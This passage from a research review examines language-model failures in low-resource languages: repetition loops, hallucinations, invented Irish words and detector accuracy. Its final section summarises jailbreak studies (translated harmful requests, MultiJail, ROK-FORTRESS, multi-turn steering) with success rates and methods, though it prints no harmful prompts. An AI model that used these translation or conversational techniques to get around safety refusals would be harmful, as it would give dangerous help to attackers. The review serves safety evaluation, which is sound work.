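Degenerate texts also spoil benchmarks that models write. Developers may turn to such benchmarks for small languages because human-written tests are scarce and expensive. A text that mostly repeats one word is a poor test of how well a system translates. It may also favour the model that wrote it. When Gemini translated its own text about mobile phones, it left out the loop and ended the sentence normally. Gemini kept the loop in 90% of its translations of its own degenerate Aymara texts, while each of the other models kept it in 94%. The difference is only two texts out of 52, but the Bemba texts showed the same pattern,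 with 81% for Gemini and 86% and 95% for the others.

Each model ranked itself first when it both wrote the texts and graded the translations. Loops cannot be the main reason, because Claude produced none and still showed the largest bias in its own favour. Xu and colleagues found that bias in grading added to the bias from the texts. Selecting the most varied texts reduced the bias from the texts for all three models.

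### Looping translations

Dedicated translation systems have the same problem. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, studied M2M-100, a family of three open systems covering 100 languages. They counted loops and translations detached from their source text as severe failures. The three systems failed in an average of 11% to 15% of translations between English and low-resource languages. The medians were 1.4% to 2.9%, so a few very bad language pairs account for much of the average. For high-resource languages, the average was at most 0.025%.

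Loops made up a smaller share of failures in low-resource languages than elsewhere, but they were probably still more frequent there because failures of all kinds were much more common. Even if only one in ten low-resource failures was a loop, the loop rate would exceed 1%, whereas the rate of all failures in medium-resource languages was at most 0.25%.

Translation systems built on language models can also get stuck in repetition loops. In *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025) tested ALMA-7B-R, a version of Llama 2 adapted for translation, on half a million English news sentences per target language. It failed severely in 0.01% of translations into German, 0.08% into Icelandic and 0.46% into Chinese. Scarcity of training text cannot explain why Chinese fared worse than Icelandic,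 because Chinese has far more of it. Across the five target languages, 58% to 86% of the severe failures were loops. The average failure rate was 0.127%, well below the 1.74% of NLLB-3.3B, a conventional translation system, although the team regards systems built on language models as more prone to such failures in general. Training the model to prefer sound translations over its own failed ones reduced its average rate to 0.005%.

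Adapting a model to a narrow task can make loops more common. *The Challenge of Achieving Attributability in Multilingual Table-to-Text Generation with Question-Answer Blueprints* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned to turn tables into sentences were very prone to repetition, especially outside English. In one Swahili sentence about women with a high level of education, the model kept repeating "cha juu" ("high").

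### Answers in the wrong language

A model may also write fluent text in a language the user did not ask for. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) calls this language confusion and gives the example of a model defaulting to English. The usual test, the Language Confusion Benchmark, covers 15 languages. Some prompts are in the language the model should use, and others are in English but ask for an answer in another language. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored between 96% and 98% on the benchmark.

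*Lost in the Tower of Babel* (Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos, 2026) tested many more languages on five newer models: the open models Qwen 3.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, and the closed models Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models mostly used the right language when writing short stories and holding language lessons in 203 languages. This was harder in longer writing, which was tested in 141 languages, grouped by the six resource classes that Joshi and colleagues defined. All five models were almost perfect in class 5, which includes English and Spanish, and performed similarly to one another in classes 2 to 4. In classes 0 and 1, which have the least text, they kept to the requested language much less reliably and differed clearly from one another, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite doing best.

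The instructions allowed the models to decline tasks they could not do reliably, but the models seldom declined. On the shorter tasks, they usually attempted more than 94% of requests. Asking a model in advance which languages it supports does not help much either. When Mukherjee and colleagues asked Llama 4 Maverick this question in 20 wordings, its lists ranged from one language to 183.

The test identified the language of each answer with GlotLID, the automatic classifier that FineWeb-2 also uses. Such classifiers often confuse closely related languages, and models are also likely to switch between them. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that a model strong in Spanish and Portuguese could understand an instruction in Mirandese, a small language of Portugal, but write it badly. An answer that mixes Mirandese with Portuguese has no single correct label. The prompts were also machine-translated,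 and a poor translation could itself lead a model to answer in the wrong language.

Another approach is to check each word. *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (2026) defines the off-target rate as the share of words in a text that do not appear in a dictionary of the requested language. This can detect a few English words in an otherwise correct answer. But small dictionaries leave out many names and inflected forms, which would count as errors. Words shared with a neighbouring language would also count as correct, even in text written in that language.

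Forcing a model to stay in one language can cause repetition loops to return. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) switched the output of four small models from English to Chinese by changing their internal activations. Strong changes in the later layers increased repetition, even when the output stayed in Chinese. The effect might be worse in languages the models handle less well, but the experiments did not test this.

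### Sampling penalties and their limits

Most remedies for loops change how the program picks tokens without changing the model. The simplest is a higher temperature. Pipis and colleagues found that this reduced looping in every reasoning model they tested, but smaller models still wrote longer answers than necessary because they had not learned to make better progress. Higher temperatures can also make the content worse. In Chen and Wang's tests of structured text, Llama 3.1 8B never looped to the length limit at temperature 1 without top-p, but it produced only 47% of the items requested, compared with 66% at its recommended settings. In a language that a model knows poorly, a higher temperature would probably also produce more wrong words.

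A repetition penalty makes tokens that are already in the text less likely to be generated again. A model gives each possible next token a score, and the token's probability is proportional to *e* raised to that score. *Penalty Decoding* (2023) describes the standard method, which divides the score of any token already in the text by a constant greater than 1. If the loop's next token scores 6 and the best unused alternative scores 4, the loop token is *e*², or about 7.4, times as probable. A penalty of 1.3 lowers its score to about 4.6, which makes it only about 1.9 times as probable.

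This penalty is the same after two repetitions as after fifty, while the model's probability of continuing the loop keeps rising. In ten of the eleven models Chen and Wang tested, a similar fixed penalty left 77% to 100% of passages locked in a loop. A frequency penalty, which grows each time a token occurs, left none locked through the last ten repetitions when it counted tokens across the whole text. When it counted only the last 64 tokens, as some software does by default, most passages in those ten models stayed locked.

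Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025), in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, report that standard penalties still left degenerate repetition in up to 4% or more of outputs from open reasoning models. Their alternative, based on file compression, lowers the probability of text that a compression program could store compactly as a copy of earlier text. It eliminated degenerate repetition in their tests.

Stronger penalties also suppress repetition that the text needs. Lazaridis and colleagues applied a penalty of 1.3 to a small Gemma 4 model that was writing code, which has to reuse the same commands. In 22 of 30 attempts, the code turned into invented syntax and ran to the length limit. A penalty of 1.15 did not affect the code. The 1.3 penalty also altered refusals, turning "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus".

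Some languages repeat words as part of their grammar. *Looks can be Deceptive* (2024) gives Hindi examples such as "dhire dhire" ("slowly slowly"), which means "gradually". A repetition penalty makes the required second word less probable. It may also make recurring word endings less probable. Before its loop begins, the Aymara text about mobile phones correctly uses the ending "-ñataki" ("in order to") on several verbs in one sentence. If the tokeniser splits that ending from the verb, the penalty applies from its second use. The risk is greater in languages that build words from many such parts, because tokenisers split their words into more pieces. *VerChol* (2026) lists 3.5 tokens per word for Malayalam with GPT-4o's tokeniser, compared with 1.2 for English. None of these studies measured how much harm penalties do in such languages.

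Penalties triggered only by longer repeated passages should cause less of this harm. DRY, a method popular among people who run models on their own computers, penalises a token only if it would extend a sequence that has already appeared. By default it starts with very short sequences, and in Chen and Wang's tests it lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points. They propose a penalty that applies only when the same 24 tokens have already been followed by the same continuation at least twice. An ordinary doubled word or a recurring ending would not trigger it on its own, but a four-token word stuck in a loop would trigger it after about eight copies. With this penalty in place of DRY's, one of 1,800 structured outputs looped to the length limit, and accuracy in mathematics was the same as without DRY.

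## False facts and invented words

Researchers use the term "hallucination" for output that reads well but is false or has no basis in its source text. Hallucinations are harder to notice than repetition loops, which even a reader who doesn't know the language can spot.

### Three kinds of hallucination

A model can make a false statement about the world, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in London. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) distinguishes this from output that departs from a text the user supplied, such as a summary of a passage on climate change that includes a claim not in the passage.

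Information that a model adds to a translation may still be true. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, describe a language model that translated "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" from English into Dutch as North Korea's programme. The source sentence names no country, though the guess may well be right.

A model can also write words that do not exist. *Synthetic Fluency* (Castilho, Fitzsimmons and colleagues, 2025) studies such words in translations into Irish and classes them as departures from the source text. But an invented word can appear in a sentence whose facts are all correct, and a fact-checker who works from an English translation of that sentence may never see it.

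### Facts that a model can state only in some languages

A model may answer a question correctly in English but wrongly in another language. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. When asked for the capital of Irion County, Texas, the model correctly answered Mertzon in English and German, but gave Albemarle in Hindi and Harbor Beach in Bengali. On a test of 2,500 questions about capitals, its accuracy was 86% in English, 44% in Hindi and 31% in Urdu.

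Part of this gap comes from the test. The team counted an answer as correct only if it contained the exact reference answer, so an unusual Hindi spelling of "Mertzon" would count as wrong. But when they checked samples by hand, this rule was right more than 88% of the time outside English. About 8% of the translated questions and answers on capitals also had errors. Together, these problems are too small to explain most of the gap.

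The model probably learned about Irion County from English pages. If the Hindi question produces different activations from the English one, the model may not retrieve "Mertzon". The answer still has to be a place name, so the model writes a plausible one. Alternatively, the model may retrieve the right name but be unable to spell it in Hindi script, because it has rarely or never seen the name written that way.

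Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024), in *Multilingual hallucination gaps*, provide evidence that difficulty retrieving facts is part of the problem. They asked six open models for biographies in 19 languages, writing some requests in the target language and others in English with an instruction to answer in the target language. A language model then split each biography into individual statements and checked them against English Wikipedia. For low-resource languages, the average accuracy score was 48% when the request was in the target language and 57% when it was in English. The biographies were in the same languages both times, so difficulty in writing those languages cannot easily explain the difference. However, they discarded answers in the wrong language, which were more common after English requests, so the two sets are not perfectly matched.

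Weak knowledge of a language can also cause the other kinds of hallucination. If a model processes an Icelandic passage poorly, it may answer questions about it with plausible details that are not in the passage. If it has learned a technical term in English but not in Irish, it can invent an Irish word by combining smaller tokens, since its output is not limited to dictionary words.

### Estimated rates in 30 languages

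Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, found no tendency for models to hallucinate more in languages with less text. They tested eleven open models, with up to 9 billion parameters, on about 51,000 questions in 30 languages. GPT-4 wrote the questions from Wikipedia articles in each language, and the models had to answer without seeing the articles.

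Nobody could check all the answers by hand, so the team trained a detector to compare each answer with the article and flag the hallucinated tokens. The detector made many mistakes, which they corrected for with this formula:

hallucination rate = (P × H) / (R × N)

H is the number of tokens the detector flags and N is the total number of tokens. P is the detector's precision, the share of flagged tokens that are hallucinated. R is its recall, the share of hallucinated tokens that it flags. Suppose the detector flags 1,000 of 10,000 tokens, with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.75. About 600 of the flagged tokens are then hallucinated. These are three-quarters of all the hallucinated tokens, so the total is about 800, or 8% of the 10,000 tokens.

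The formula required the detector's precision and recall in every language. The team paid people to label hallucinations in Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. For the other 25 languages, they used answers into which GPT-4 had deliberately inserted errors. The detector found these errors much more easily than the hallucinations people had labelled. In German, its combined score for precision and recall was 89.5 on GPT-4's labels and 65.0 on human labels.

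The formula depends only on the ratio of precision to recall, so the estimate does not change if both are too high by the same factor. In the five languages with human labels, estimates from the two methods correlated strongly (0.83). The team could not run this check in any low-resource language, where GPT-4's own writing may also have been worse.

The models' average hallucination rates were between 7% and 12% of tokens. Sindhi, with only 18,000 Wikipedia articles, had the lowest rate (5.8%), and Hebrew had the highest (16.8%). The rates did not correlate with a language's share of Common Crawl or the size of its Wikipedia. Models wrote longer answers in languages they handled well, so those answers contained more hallucinated tokens in total, but the rate was unrelated to answer length.

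Smaller models hallucinated more. So did models that officially support more languages, although that correlation (0.88) comes from only a handful of model families.

### Evidence that rates rise as resources fall

Thoresen and Smart found a clear difference between languages in a test where the models do have the source text. They gave five open models Wikipedia passages with questions whose answers appear word for word in the passage. A classifier marked each token of the model's answer as supported or unsupported. The table shows the share of answers with at least one unsupported token. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

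| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3% | 6% | 13% | 27% |
| Cogito-Qwen-32B | 1% | 6% | 9% | 18% |
| Cogito-Llama-70B | 3% | 6% | 8% | 19% |

The 60% figure comes from a very small model. The larger models did much better, but even they had at least six times as many flagged answers in Icelandic as in English. Model size therefore helps explain why some of these rates are so high, but not why they differ between languages.

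The method could account for some of the difference. Thoresen and Smart did not correct for the classifier's mistakes, and they warn that it may wrongly flag more tokens in lower-resource languages. They report its accuracy only for Danish and German, at about 90% for each. Tokenisation could also inflate the Icelandic figures, because an answer split into more tokens is more likely to contain one that is wrongly flagged. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of tokens, it will flag about 10% of correct ten-token answers and 18% of correct twenty-token answers. However, the share of flagged tokens, which avoids most of this problem, was also much higher in Icelandic (15% for the largest model, compared with 2% in English).

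Four languages are also too few to establish a trend. Rates varied so much across the 30 languages in the earlier study that a different four could have shown no pattern or the opposite pattern.

Chataigner and colleagues collected biographies in more languages, and their accuracy did fall as language resources decreased. When the request was in the target language, the average score was 72% in English, 69% in other high-resource languages, 61% in medium-resource languages and 48% in low-resource ones. The number of statements per biography also fell, from 82 in English to 34 in low-resource languages. The scoring penalises answers with fewer than ten statements, which probably exaggerates the gap somewhat.

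The choice of questions may explain much of the disagreement. Chataigner and colleagues asked about the same 485 people in every language, most of whom were well known in the English-speaking world. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues drew their questions from each language's own Wikipedia, so the Sindhi questions may have been easier than the Hebrew ones. Their measure also ignores how much an answer leaves out, so a short, vague answer can have a low error rate. When the questions are the same, as in the biographies and the test on capitals, models make more factual errors in low-resource languages. But this does not mean that a larger share of what they write in those languages is false. These results all come from open models that are far weaker than the best models of 2026.

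### Invented words in Irish

Castilho and colleagues had GPT-4 and the smaller GPT-4 Mini translate two technology articles and a talk on synthetic life from English into Irish. They then searched the translations for invented nouns and verbs and checked whether each followed Irish rules of spelling and word formation.

| Model | Invented words | Followed the rules | Broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
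| GPT-4 | 21 | 15 (71%) | 6 |
| GPT-4 Mini | 52 | 21 (40%) | 31 |

GPT-4 invented about one word per 1,200 tokens, and Mini about one per 500. Ordinary news articles had produced no invented words in a pilot test, so the team chose texts full of technical terms. They also told the models to translate everything except names, and asked again if any English words remained. This probably encouraged the models to invent words, since they could not leave a difficult term in English.

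Some invented words were Irish versions of English ones. For "blades", Mini wrote "blaide" instead of the real word "lanna". Others combined real Irish words in meaningless ways. Mini's "gaothmhoill", for "windmill", joins "gaoth" ("wind") and "moill" ("delay"), perhaps because "moill" looks like "mill". GPT-4 translated "we sequenced" as "shraitheamar", which treats the noun "sraith" ("series") as a verb. The invented verb has the correct ending for "we" and the "h" that Irish adds after the first consonant in the past tense.

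A learner would probably find such words hard to spot. Someone who has studied Irish for a year or two can check whether a verb has the right ending, and "shraitheamar" does. Mini's "aknowimid", for "you know", is easier to spot because traditional Irish spelling has no "k". A word missing from the dictionary may still be real, because Irish forms compounds freely, dictionaries do not list every inflected form, and the national terminology database keeps adding new terms.

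Castilho and colleagues also point out that many of the invented words resemble those learners make by adding Irish endings to English words. A learner who might have made up the same word has little reason to doubt it. However, the study did not test whether learners or fluent speakers notice that the words are invented.

A better model may not reduce this problem much. GPT-4 produced about a fifth as many rule-breaking words as Mini, but about 70% as many well-formed ones. The counts are small and both models are now old, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

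Some invented words might be useful. GPT-4 translated "Archaea", a group of single-celled organisms, into Irish as "Seanríochtaí", or "old kingdoms". The team found no official Irish term and considered this a good attempt. People coin words in much the same way, but a reader of the translation cannot tell that the model made this one up.

### Checks by speakers of other languages

In *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages*, DeRenzi, Dixon and colleagues (2025) asked native-speaking linguists to judge sentences that language models had written in ten African languages, including Yoruba. The linguists recorded whether every word in a sentence was real and rated how natural the sentence sounded from 1 to 7. Eight of the ten languages scored above 5. The team illustrates a 5 with the English sentence "Many foods from community can help us health-wise", which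 is understandable but clearly odd.

This task was easier than the Irish one. The sentences had 5 to 15 words and no set content, so the models could keep to common words, whereas a translator has to deal with whatever terms the source text contains.

Yoruba translation was very poor in 2023. In *How Good are Commercial Large Language Models on African Languages?* (2023), researchers who understand Yoruba examined three examples from ChatGPT. It translated a clause meaning "when water becomes too hot" as "Water is poured into the container", and in another example it swapped the words for "man" and "woman". Its Yoruba was full of misspellings and often lacked the accents and dots that distinguish one word from another. Three examples are too few to estimate an error rate, and current models are much better.

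There seems to be no comparable check for Quechua or Māori. The Waikato experiments recorded false facts in Māori, such as Llama 2's answer about the Treaty of Waitangi, but did not measure how common they were.

*Investigating Hallucination in Conversations for Low Resource Languages* (2025) reports that native speakers who checked replies in conversations found some entirely hallucinated ones in Hindi and Farsi, while those in Mandarin were mostly only partly hallucinated. In one Mandarin conversation, GPT-3.5 praised a dish that nobody had mentioned.

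### Translations detached from their source

A translation system can produce a fluent sentence that is almost unrelated to the original, which Guerreiro and colleagues call a detached hallucination. They looked for these by measuring how much each output depended on the source sentence and how much on the words the system had already written.

Severe failures, which include loops and output unrelated to the source, were more common in translation out of English than into it. The smallest M2M-100 system failed severely in 6.2% of translations out of English and 1.8% of those into English. Speakers of small languages who read only the translation cannot tell when it is unrelated to the source.

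Training data probably causes many of these failures. Switching from one M2M-100 system to another usually fixed loops but often did not fix detached translations. All three systems learned from the same sentence pairs, and the 2021 audit of web corpora showed that such collections can contain many pairs of sentences that are not translations of each other.

However, SMaLL100, a smaller system trained to imitate the largest of the three, failed in 2.4% of translations to and from low-resource languages, compared with 11% to 15% for the full systems. Its developers trained it on the same amount of text for every language pair, and Guerreiro and colleagues think its design also makes it rely more on the source text. SMaLL100's translations were not necessarily better overall.

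In *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026) tested commercial systems on sentences about COVID-19 in 36 languages. Some systems scored below 5 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, when translating from English into a few languages such as Dinka. In the team's guide, any score below 10 is "almost useless". The team takes such low scores from language models as a sign of hallucination, but overlap alone cannot distinguish a translation unrelated to the source from one that is just bad.

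Smaller additions are harder to detect. The added "North Korea" in the Dutch example fits the topic and barely changes the overall meaning, so software that compares the meaning of the two sentences can miss it. Vasileva and Sim had translators review 197 English-Italian translations, and 22 contained additions of this kind. Their study covered only high-resource languages, so it is unclear how common these additions are in low-resource ones.

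### Whether automatic detectors still work

If detectors of wrong answers worked equally well in every language, they could warn users where models are least reliable. Datta and colleagues trained small classifiers to detect wrong answers from a model's internal activations. The table compares the Llama model's accuracy on questions about capitals with the detector's score. The score is the percentage chance that the detector rates a random wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a random correct one, so guessing would score 50.

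| Language | Model's accuracy | Detector's score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 86% | 80 |
| German | 74% | 77 |
| Hindi | 44% | 65 |
| Bengali | 37% | 69 |
| Urdu | 31% | 71 |

The detector lost much less accuracy than the model did. Datta and colleagues suggest this is because the detector chooses between only two options, while the model has to choose each token from a large vocabulary. They also found that the model's probabilities were more spread out in low-resource languages. The activations may therefore contain signs of uncertainty even when the answer reads fluently.

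These results depend on training the detector in the language where it will be used. A similar detector trained only on English answers scored between 54 and 57 in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, barely better than guessing. Training it on all five languages raised these scores to between 68 and 73. Developers therefore need answers marked right or wrong in each language. They also need access to the model's activations, which companies do not normally give to outsiders. The tests covered only short answers and multiple-choice questions, so they do not show whether a detector would catch an invented word.

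Other detectors also do worse in languages with less text. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) presents a detector that scored 98.4% on an English test and 96.2% in French when checking one model's answers. It did less well in Bengali and worst in Amharic. In *Halluverse-M^3*, Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked language models to find and classify hallucinations in English, Arabic, Turkish and Hindi. The models were most accurate in English and least accurate in Hindi, which has hundreds of millions of speakers and far more text than Yoruba or Māori.

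## How often models refuse harmful requests in low-resource languages

In 2023, GPT-4 refused 99% of harmful requests in English but gave harmful help with just over half of the same requests in isiZulu. Most leading models from 2025 show little or no gap between high-resource languages and languages such as Bengali and Swahili. But the improvement is uneven, and some of the evidence for it is weaker than it appears.

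Studies of harmful requests in low-resource languages usually sort the model's responses into three groups: harmful help, safe responses (usually refusals), and responses that are neither, such as gibberish or an answer to a different question. The harmful response rate counts only the first group. A low rate can therefore mean that the model refuses reliably, or that it handles the language too poorly to give useful answers.

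### GPT-4 in 2023

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful requests from an English test set into twelve languages. They sent each version to GPT-4, translated the responses back into English and labelled them by hand. GPT-4 gave harmful responses to just under 1% of the requests in English. The study's best-known figure for low-resource languages is 79%.

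That figure combines results from four languages. A request counted as successful if GPT-4 gave harmful help in at least one of them. The rate for each language alone was lower.

| Language | Harmful help | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| isiZulu | 53% | 17% | 30% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43% | 45% | 12% |
| Hmong | 29% | 5% | 67% |
| Guarani | 16% | 18% | 66% |
| English | 1% | 99% | 0% |

The four low-resource rates average 35%, but the combined rate, the share of requests that succeeded in at least one of the languages, is much higher because different requests succeeded in different languages. If success in each language had been independent of success in the others, 16% of requests (0.47 × 0.57 × 0.71 × 0.84) would have failed in all four and 84% would have succeeded at least once, which is close to the actual figure. The combined rate applies to an attacker who tries every request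 in all four languages. For someone who asks once, in isiZulu, the rate is 53%. Yong and colleagues also tested a popular English jailbreak, which succeeded 56% of the time, more often than any single low-resource language but less often than the four combined.

GPT-4 refused far fewer requests in Hmong than in isiZulu, yet it also gave harmful help less often, because two-thirds of its Hmong responses were unclear. In the unclear responses across these languages, GPT-4 sometimes only named the language or translated the request into English. Other times it repeated itself in a loop or misread the request, for example by taking "script" to mean the script of a play. GPT-4's poor Hmong limited the harm, but a later model that writes Hmong well would have to refuse the requests GPT-4 failed to answer to prevent the same harm.

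In the other eight languages, which have more text, the highest harmful response rate was 13.3%, in Bengali. The rate was 10.4% in Thai, 6.5% in Hindi and 0.6% in Italian.

### Ordinary users and attackers

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes users who ask a harmful question in their own language, and who may not be trying to get past any safeguard, from attackers who add a jailbreak to the request. In one example of the first kind, a question about self-harm, ChatGPT responded safely in English and Chinese but not in Thai or Swahili.

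To test both cases, the team built MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests. Native speakers translated the requests from English into nine languages, and other native speakers checked a sample. Human translation and checking avoided a weakness of the study by Yong and colleagues, where bad machine translation may have caused some of the unclear responses. The team translated the responses into English with Google Translate, and GPT-4 graded them. In an earlier trial, GPT-4's grades had agreed closely with those of human graders.

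The table shows harmful response rates for requests without a jailbreak in seven of the ten languages. ChatGPT refers to the GPT-3.5 version from mid-2023.

| Language | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Chinese | 2.2% | 3.5% |
| Vietnamese | 7.9% | 4.8% |
| Thai | 18.1% | 5.1% |
| Swahili | 7.9% | 6.3% |
| Javanese | 8.6% | 11.4% |
| Bengali | 28.3% | 12.7% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that harmful responses were about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones other than English. The average rates of harmful responses were 14.9% and 4.3% for ChatGPT, and 10.2% and 3.6% for GPT-4. ChatGPT's result depends heavily on Bengali. Without it, the low-resource average falls to 8.3%, which is below the 11.3% for the medium-resource languages (Arabic, Korean and Thai). GPT-4's result depends less on Bengali, since the other two low-resource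 languages, Swahili and Javanese, still average 8.9%.

The harmful response rate also depends heavily on the choice of requests. In a smaller trial, the team gave ChatGPT 15 requests that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 had used as difficult cases, machine-translated into 30 languages. The rate was about 11% in high-resource languages and 55% in low-resource ones.

Adding an English jailbreak raised the rates in every language. ChatGPT gave harmful help with 72% of English requests and an average of 81% in the other nine languages, while GPT-4 did so with 28% and 41%. The amount of text available in a language now made little difference. ChatGPT's rate was 79% in low-resource languages and 82% in high-resource ones, and GPT-4's was 45% and 40%. Deng and colleagues suggest that the jailbreak's effect was so strong that the language hardly mattered.

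The two 2023 studies report similar rates for the languages they both tested. In Bengali, GPT-4 gave harmful help for 13.3% of requests in one and 12.7% in the other, although the requests and translations were different. The much higher figures from Yong and colleagues come from other languages, such as isiZulu, which has about a ninth of Swahili's share of Common Crawl. The difference remains when both studies count the requests for which GPT-4 gave harmful help in at least one language. The share was 23% across the three low-resource languages in MultiJail and 79% across the four languages in Yong and colleagues' study.

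Deng and colleagues also tested smaller open models. Llama 2 gave harmful help with only 1.3% of the Bengali requests, a tenth of GPT-4's rate, but 41% of its Bengali responses were irrelevant or unnatural. SeaLLM-v2, which its developers trained for Southeast Asian languages, gave harmful help with 4.4% of requests in Thai and 6.0% in Javanese, compared with 26.0% in Bengali and 30.5% in Swahili. This suggests that even a small model can respond more safely in a low-resource language if its training covers that language.

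### MultiJail on newer models

The 2023 results still influence how researchers describe the problem. In their 2026 review, Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that low-resource languages have a persistent safety gap, and they begin their account of translated requests with the 79% figure and the threefold difference. Both figures are for models that are now more than three years old.

*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) repeated the MultiJail test on 13 newer models and collected 81,900 responses. The team came from the company Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, a government body. Across all models, the harmful response rate was 24.5% in the low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) and 22.2% in the high-resource languages, which this time included English. The table shows the gap between the two groups for each model. A positive number means the model gave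 harmful responses more often in the low-resource languages.

| Model | Developer | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | Alibaba | −1.5 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | −1.5 |
| Llama 4 | Meta | −1.1 |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | −0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | −0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | −0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Google | +0.7 |
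| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | +2.8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | +8.8 |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | LG | +9.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | +17.4 |

Lee and colleagues write that all the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models had gaps within one point, but their figure for Gemini 3 Pro is 2.8. Even so, ten of the 13 models had gaps of less than three points, and those ten gaps average slightly below zero. Nearly all of the overall difference comes from the last three models in the table. Two of them are small open models from 2024, although the paper gives 2025–2026 as the release dates for the whole set. The third, Mistral Large 3, is large and recent, so the problem is not confined to small or old models. Gemma 2 9B is also small and from 2024 but does not have the problem.

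The overall rates are surprisingly high. In 2023, GPT-4 gave harmful help with under 4% of plain requests in high-resource languages, while these newer models averaged 22%. The reason may be that the team sent each request twice, once on its own and once with a jailbreak, as in the original study. That would account for the 81,900 responses, since thirteen models, ten languages and 315 requests make 40,950 combinations, exactly half that number.

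If so, the comparison with 2023 needs care, because the gap between languages was already much smaller, relative to the overall rate, when prompts included a jailbreak. Averaging the 2023 plain and jailbreak results in the same way, with English counted as a high-resource language, gives a gap of about 6 points for ChatGPT and 7 for GPT-4. A fall from 7 points to around zero would still be a clear improvement for OpenAI's models, but a smaller one than the fall from a threefold difference to none that the paper's summary suggests. There could also still be a gap for plain requests that the average doesn't show.

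MultiJail has been public since 2023, so developers may have used it to train or check their models. It also includes none of the four languages in which GPT-4 did worst, which include isiZulu and Hmong.

The main part of *ROK-FORTRESS* compares English with Korean, a medium-resource language. It consists of 1,235 requests about national security and public safety, most with a jailbreak. A panel of LLM judges scored each response from 0 to 100 for the amount and seriousness of its harmful content. Across 14 models, scores averaged 10 points lower in Korean than in English.

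Part of this difference came from the jailbreaks. When the team asked directly, without them, Korean's advantage became small for closed models and reversed for open ones. A jailbreak written and tuned in English may lose some of its effect in translation, which can make a model look safer in the other language than it is. Lee and colleagues also mention a study based on item-response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, in which some leading models gave more harmful help in English than in lower-resource languages.

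### Single requests and conversations in African languages

Marx and Dunaiski tested seven commercial models from 2024 and early 2025 in isiZulu, isiXhosa, Afrikaans and Swahili. They translated existing English requests by machine and kept only those whose meaning changed least when translated back. This left 47 single requests, all from MultiJail, and 55 multi-turn conversations. People labelled every response.

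For single requests, only DeepSeek-V3 had a harmful response rate above 10%. Its rate was 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Swahili, or about eight and six requests. Every model had its lowest rate in English, but the differences between languages were not statistically significant (p = 0.089). With only 47 requests, a modest difference could easily have failed to reach significance.

Marx and Dunaiski's results do not show a large fall in the rate for Swahili. They contrast their results with a rate of 83.5% for ChatGPT in 2023 and conclude that safeguards have improved greatly, but the 83.5% comes from the part of the MultiJail study that added a jailbreak. Marx and Dunaiski tested plain requests, for which ChatGPT's rate in Swahili was 7.9%.

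The evidence of a fall is better for isiZulu. GPT-4 gave harmful responses to 53% of requests in 2023, while the highest rate among the seven newer models was 17.4%. The two studies used different requests, so the size of the fall is uncertain. But poor translation is unlikely to explain the fall, since Marx and Dunaiski discarded the worst translations and the 2023 study kept them all.

Conversations produced harmful responses far more often. Marx and Dunaiski took 55 conversations from a collection in which people had steered models towards a harmful goal over several turns in English, and replayed them in translation. They then asked native speakers to improve the opening request and carry on the conversation themselves with three of the models. The table shows the average harmful response rates.

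| Language | Replayed automatically | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 73% | 88% |
| Afrikaans | 69% | 89% |
| Swahili | 62% | 63% |
| isiZulu | 49% | 62% |
| isiXhosa | 46% | 58% |

The conversations produced harmful responses least often in isiZulu and isiXhosa, the two languages with the least text. The 2023 studies found the opposite for single requests. Irrelevant and nonsensical responses were more common in these two languages, so the lower rates do not mean that the models refused more reliably. The selection of conversations also pushed up the English rate, because each one had already worked in English.

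Marx and Dunaiski attribute the higher rates with native speakers to better translation. But the speakers could also change their approach during the conversation, and even in English, which needed no translation, the rate rose by 15 points, more than in isiZulu or isiXhosa. Individual skill also made a large difference, with rates for the three isiZulu speakers ranging from 29% to 79%. Only one person tested Swahili, and the paper's breakdown by model uses only 9 to 26 conversations per language.

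Despite these limits, the results suggest that an attacker willing to hold a long conversation had little reason to switch languages, because English already worked in most cases. Even Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most resistant model overall, gave harmful help in 53% of the replayed English conversations. All seven models have since been replaced.

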